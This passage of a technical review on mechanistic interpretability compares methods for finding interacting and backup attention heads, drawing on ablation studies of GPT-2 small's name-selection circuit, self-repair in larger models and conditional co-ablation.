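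Now suppose we want to remove the two of the three components whose joint removal does the most damage. A linear fit at p = 0.02 gives coefficients of 0.8 for a and b and 10 for c, so it removes c and one of the backups, which does 10 points of damage. Removing a and b would do 40. A linear fit at p = 0.5 would choose a and b, because their coefficients are the largest. A method's success can therefore depend as much on the masks as on whether it models interactions, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that their linear method worked better at high mask rates.

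Interactions can matter even for Bair and colleagues' purpose. If two heads are both needed for one step, a linear ranking may select both, although removing the second adds no damage once the first is gone. The full greedy search avoids this. On all four tasks, removing the five heads it selected did more damage than removing the five selected by the one-shot search. These are single runs, but they suggest that accounting for interactions can improve a list of five heads.

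Using the linear model only to rank heads avoids part of the dispute. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a study of communication between language models, ranks 1,152 heads with a Lasso fitted to 200 masks that each remove about 5% of the heads. It calls the additive model "a ranking heuristic" and does not assume that heads act independently. This is a reasonable way to choose candidates for further testing, although it can still miss backup heads.

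### What a matched test would need

A fair comparison would fit the Lasso and ProxySPEX to the same masks, with the same heads, questions and method of removal. It would use each fitted model to choose five heads to remove and, separately, half of the heads to keep, then measure the results on new questions. Repeating this with different random masks would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

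A Lasso with a separate term for every pair would also be a useful comparison. For 96 heads, it would have 96 single terms and 4,560 pair terms, few enough to fit directly. Kang and colleagues recommend a direct Lasso when the number of components and the size of the interactions are both small. If it did as well as ProxySPEX, pair interactions would be enough for the task and ProxySPEX's trees would be unnecessary.

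The test would need at least two mask rates, and working with 96 heads allows a useful middle one. Removing 20 heads at a time, as Bair and colleagues do in the whole model, would mask about 21% of the 96. With 5,000 masks, each pair would be off together about 200 times, compared with twice at p = 0.02. The model would lose no more heads than in the original search, yet the test would detect backup pairs inside the chosen layers, though not backups in other layers.

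The computation would be manageable for multiple-choice questions. Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds per mask on one H100 processor, or roughly two and a half hours for 5,000 masks. GSM8K would take longer because the model has to write out its reasoning. Part of the answer would require hardly any new computation. Butler and colleagues have already fitted Lasso and ProxySPEX models, which researchers could also use to choose five heads to remove, and testing each choice would take one more evaluation.

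## Joint knockouts in circuits that are already understood

When researchers know what each head in a circuit does, they can explain interactions between heads as well as measure them. The best-studied example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to finish a sentence with the right name. Some of its heads depend on each other, some compensate when others are removed, and two make the right answer less likely. Removing heads one at a time finds the ones that detect a repeated name, but gives misleading results for the ones that produce the answer.

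### How GPT-2 small picks the name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the margin, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the repeated one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

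The model has to notice that "John" appears twice, rule it out and output the other name. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do this and sorted them into seven groups:

- Duplicate-token heads look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position.
- Previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John" as following that name.
- Induction heads, at the second "John", find that mark and so pass on the same position by a longer route.
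- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score. There are three: L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0.
- Negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the same name but lower its score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Backup name movers are eight heads that take over when the name movers are missing.

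The 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 1.1% because they count the same head at different token positions as different components. How sparse a circuit looks therefore depends on what is counted as a component.

### The discovery of backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun writing the name. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight with the largest direct influence on the output as backups. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names, and the other two mostly follow "John".

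They also tested whether the 26 heads were the whole mechanism. If so, removing the same subset of these heads from the full model and from a cut-down model containing only the 26 should leave both with the same margin. The two margins did not differ much after they removed any of ten random subsets, each with about half the circuit's heads, or each group in turn. But a greedy search, which added heads to the subset one at a time to widen the gap, found subsets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin. The random knockouts had missed this gap, though ten is a small sample.

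The MLPs showed a similar pattern. The model could still do the task after any single MLP other than the first was removed, but it failed when all of the MLPs after the first were removed together. These MLPs may back each other up, or each may contribute too little for its removal alone to cause failure.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them, but evidence against this explanation appeared a year later.

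### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other statements. Before and after each removal, they measured how much every layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer.

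When they removed attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less once the attention layer had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all the repair came from the MLPs lowering the score less, rather than from later attention layers contributing more.

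This model had trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. The experiment leaves open which heads within a layer do the compensating.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads and used ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They defined

self-repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution to it).

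If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. This kind of partial repair occurred for many late-layer heads in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head raised the score.

Some of this repair involves no other head. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation before the final scores scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where it contributes most. They consider the figure rough, because the percentages varied so much that they had to clip each one to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Zeroing a head, as Bair and colleagues do, is especially likely to shrink the stream. Zeroing one head in the last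 layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right token's score, even though the head had been adding to it.

Later heads and MLPs do the rest of the repair. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least a tenth of that head's contribution on over 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so there may be no fixed set of backups.

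Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is less worrying for researchers who only want to separate important components from unimportant ones, because importance is so uneven that a head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. This is a good argument when the repair is 30% or even 70%, but the repair is much closer to complete for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Removing name movers and backups together

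Gong and colleagues measured the damage from setting the outputs of the name movers and their backups to zero, separately and together. The intact model's margin on the sentences they used was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

A random set of the same size was approximately additive. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than their separate damages combined. Each group on its own looks almost additive. Knocking out the three name movers together does 0.28 damage against a predicted 0.30, so a researcher who had found and tested only those heads might have concluded that additivity holds here.

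Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half the margin, so other components also contribute to it. Gong and colleagues also measured each group's direct contribution towards the right name. The three name movers contribute 2.52 in the intact model. After their removal, the contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39. The backups therefore replace about 44% of the lost contribution, and the other heads replace about 46%.

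Much of the second share probably comes from the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop writing "Mary". Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing L10H7 normally raises the margin by 1.25 but lowers it by 0.27 when the name movers are already off. Normalisation contributes less. When Gong and colleagues fixed it at its values from the intact model, the backups' effect still grew by 81% as much as before.

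To test whether the backups are responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run, so the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

### Finding backups from a known starting point

Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, which builds on the conditional test described earlier. It ranks heads by how much the effect of removing each one grows once a chosen primary set is off. The effect is the change in all the model's output scores, so the method works without the right answer.

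With the three name movers as the primary set, the ranking had an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5. The best standard attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and ranking heads by single knockouts scored 0.603. Even so, only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, because they were ranked against 133 other heads. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20.

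The backup heads can be identified from the intact model more accurately than the 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the correct name gives 0.96. The backups are therefore not completely dormant. But the first ranking requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing how they work.

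Conditional co-ablation also needs a starting point, the primary set, which the researcher must supply. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing. An incomplete set is much less of a problem than a wrong one. Using only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced it to 0.74.

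A sparse search could therefore supply the starting point if it found even one primary head. The search might not need to remove that head completely. Removing a backup lowers the margin by an average of 0.047 when the name movers are at full strength, 0.076 when they are at half strength, and 0.104 when they are off. Halving the name movers therefore reveals about half of the hidden effect, which gives some support to searching with weakened heads instead of zeroed ones.

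### Pairs that depend on each other

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in the same circuit on 1,000 sentences. They removed a head by replacing its output with the one it produced on a sentence with the same wording but three different names. As before, positive numbers mean damage.

The four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that supply them with information form 36 pairs, all sub-additive. The interactions range from −0.004 to −0.503. The strongest is between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Removing them separately does 1.21 and 1.08 of damage, but removing both does about 1.79, less than the 2.30 expected if their effects were additive. The induction head still matters without L8H6 because the other S-inhibition heads can use its information.

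These interactions would hardly affect a search that turns off only a few heads at a time. L8H6's interactions with all nine suppliers add up to −1.61, so at a mask rate of 2% they would lower its coefficient by only 0.03.

The S-inhibition heads also form eight pairs with the two negative name movers. All eight are super-additive because one head depends on the other, not because the heads back each other up. Removing L8H6 lowers the margin by 1.21 and removing the negative head L10H7 raises it by 1.25, so an additive model predicts almost no change from removing both. But L10H7 relies on L8H6's output to select which name to suppress. With L8H6 gone, removing L10H7 raises the margin by only 0.62, so removing both lowers it by about 0.6. The 36 sub-additive pairs have the same kind of dependence, but the sign is different here because the dependent head is harmful.

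If a head backs up the name movers, removing it should do more damage once they are gone. Of the four backups that behave like name movers, only L10H6 fits this expectation, and the damage from removing it rises by just 0.10. For L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, the change is 0.02 or less. The change is larger for heads that look less like name movers. The damage from removing L10H2, which copies both names, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 normally pushes the output towards "John", so removing it improves the margin by 0.36, but removing it after the name movers lowers the margin by 0.24.

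Wang and colleagues may still be right about the other three, because they chose backups by how much each head writes directly to the output. A head may write more of the name once the name movers are removed, yet removing that head as well may do little damage if other heads compensate for it.

### Why removing every head does less damage

Removing all 144 heads lowers the margin by 3.68, but removing only the 26 in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing only the circuit's heads lowered the margin more in 860 of the 1,000 sentences.

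When every head's output is taken from a sentence about other people, nothing at the end of the sentence distinguishes Mary from John, so the margin should be close to zero. The loss of 3.68 from replacing all 144 heads is then roughly the whole intact margin. Removing only the circuit lowers the margin by 4.75, so the model gives "John" the higher score. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since removing them alone lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they favour the wrong name, and removing them as well recovers about 1.1. An additive model would predict a loss of 6.19 for all 144 heads, about 2.5 too much.

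The 26 circuit heads look much closer to additive as a set. The damages from knocking out each head alone sum to 5.66, only 0.91 more than the damage from knocking them all out together. But the difference is small partly because large interactions cancel. The interactions in the 36 pairs between S-inhibition heads and their suppliers sum to −3.49, and those in the eight pairs with negative heads sum to +2.62. Comparing a large set's joint damage with the sum of its single damages is therefore a weak test of additivity.

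### Which groups a sparse search would find

The table shows where each group would rank among all 144 heads by single-knockout damage, based on Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements. A search with random masks at a low rate is meant to estimate the same ranking.

| Group | Heads | Damage from removing one | Ranks by damage | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 4 | 0.51 to 1.21 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
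| Induction | 4 | 0.11 to 1.08 | 2, 8, 9, 22 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 5, 14, 16 | −0.14 to 0.00 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 0.06 to 0.45 | 7, 26 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Name mover | 3 | −0.47 to 0.38 | 10, 12, 142 | 0.82 to 2.58 |
| Backup | 8 | −0.36 to 0.34 | 11, 15, 20, 21, 29, 33, 128, 141 | −0.36 to 0.48 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | −1.25 to −0.83 | 143, 144 | −1.61 to −0.85 |

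The top nine heads all detect the repeated name or pass on its position. A perfect top-five list would contain three S-inhibition heads, one induction head and one duplicate-token head, but none of the heads that write "Mary". Removing the name mover L9H6 improves the margin by 0.47, presumably because the rest of the model overcompensates. A search for damaging knockouts would therefore rank it third from last. Removing L10H7 changes the margin more than removing any other head, but the search would also discard it because the change is an improvement.

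The last column shows the opposite test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues started from the sentence with three other names, inserted one head's output from the original sentence, and measured how much the margin rose. The three name movers raised it most, followed by three of the backups. The heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect, because the heads that receive their output are still processing the other sentence.

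Running both tests takes 288 evaluations. Together they rank the detecting heads, the name movers and several backups highly, and nobody has to supply a primary set. This also fits what Kim and colleagues found on images, where restoring heads and blocking them gave different results. But the restoring test needs a second input that differs only in the relevant information, which is easy to write for a sentence with two names and much harder for a GSM8K problem.

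### Other circuits

One component can back up some parts of a circuit and depend on others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. They removed each MLP by replacing its output with an average, and measured the damage as the fall in the average score of the valid endings relative to the invalid ones.

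| Pair | Interaction |
|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 |

All the later MLPs rely on MLP0, so the damage from removing MLP0 and a later MLP together is sub-additive. But MLP2 partly does the same job as MLP1 and MLP3, which makes those pairs super-additive. Removing MLP1 and MLP2 separately causes damage of 0.374 and 0.517, which sum to 0.891, but removing both causes 1.107. A regression that assigns MLP2 one number cannot represent both relationships. The three interchangeable heads in the study of flattering models mentioned earlier are another example of substitution.

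The pairwise results from the jet-tagging transformer are harder to use, because those for the four pairs that share a layer look like they were caused by a bug. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives another kind of evidence for interactions, by turning off all 16 heads and then restoring six one at a time. Restoring the fifth, L1H3, raises the AUC for classifying jets from 0.909 to 0.947, a larger gain than from any of the three heads before it. The paper concludes that L1H3 works only when those earlier heads are present.

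A simpler explanation is that L1H3 might have produced a large gain at any point in the sequence, because removing it alone does almost as much damage as removing the top head (1.469 against 1.491). Restoring it second would be a better test. The same study also scored 200 random sets of six heads with the other ten turned off. These sets averaged 0.869, and eight did at least as well as the chosen circuit, which scored 0.953. With only 16 heads, those 200 sets are enough to fit a linear model and test it on held-out sets. Testing all 65,536 combinations might even be practical for such a small network, and would measure every interaction exactly.

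The compiled programs described earlier are a poor substitute for circuits like these because most of them show no interactions. Even in the 30 programs that do show some, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found none for nearly half of the component-input pairs where patching changed the output.

### From one small model to larger ones

Gong and colleagues had a documented list of backups to check against only for the name task in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and again found that only a few heads directly affect the choice of name. Some of those heads don't attend to the names at all, so the details of the circuit evidently don't carry over even to the next size up.

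Some evidence suggests that interactions matter at least as much in larger models. If a head doesn't interact with the rest of the model, removing it hurts performance as much as restoring it helps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by each effect on the name task. The rank correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Part of this drop may come from the larger model having more heads with almost no effect, whose ranks are close to random. The correlation also depends on the comparison sentence. It was 0.92 in GPT-2 small when that sentence only swapped the two names.

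Gong and colleagues also tried conditional co-ablation on eight other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set, then removed ten more heads along with them and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones in all eight models.

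But ordinary single knockouts did about as well. Removing the ten heads they chose did more damage than removing co-ablation's ten in three of the models, and the two methods were nearly tied in a fourth. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads chosen by single knockouts did 3.8 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 2.9 times for co-ablation's. These results are little evidence that larger models have important backups that single knockouts miss. Induction heads may also be a poor test case for finding backups, since Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models don't seem to compensate for their removal.

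The number-reading heads in Llama 3.1 8B would make a more useful test. The two main heads, L15H13 and L16H21, could serve as the primary set. The greedy search results gave some indication that L18H18 might partly compensate when they are removed. The test should be quick on short sums that need only one output token. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of the instruction-tuned version in six minutes on a single GPU, using 48 prompts.
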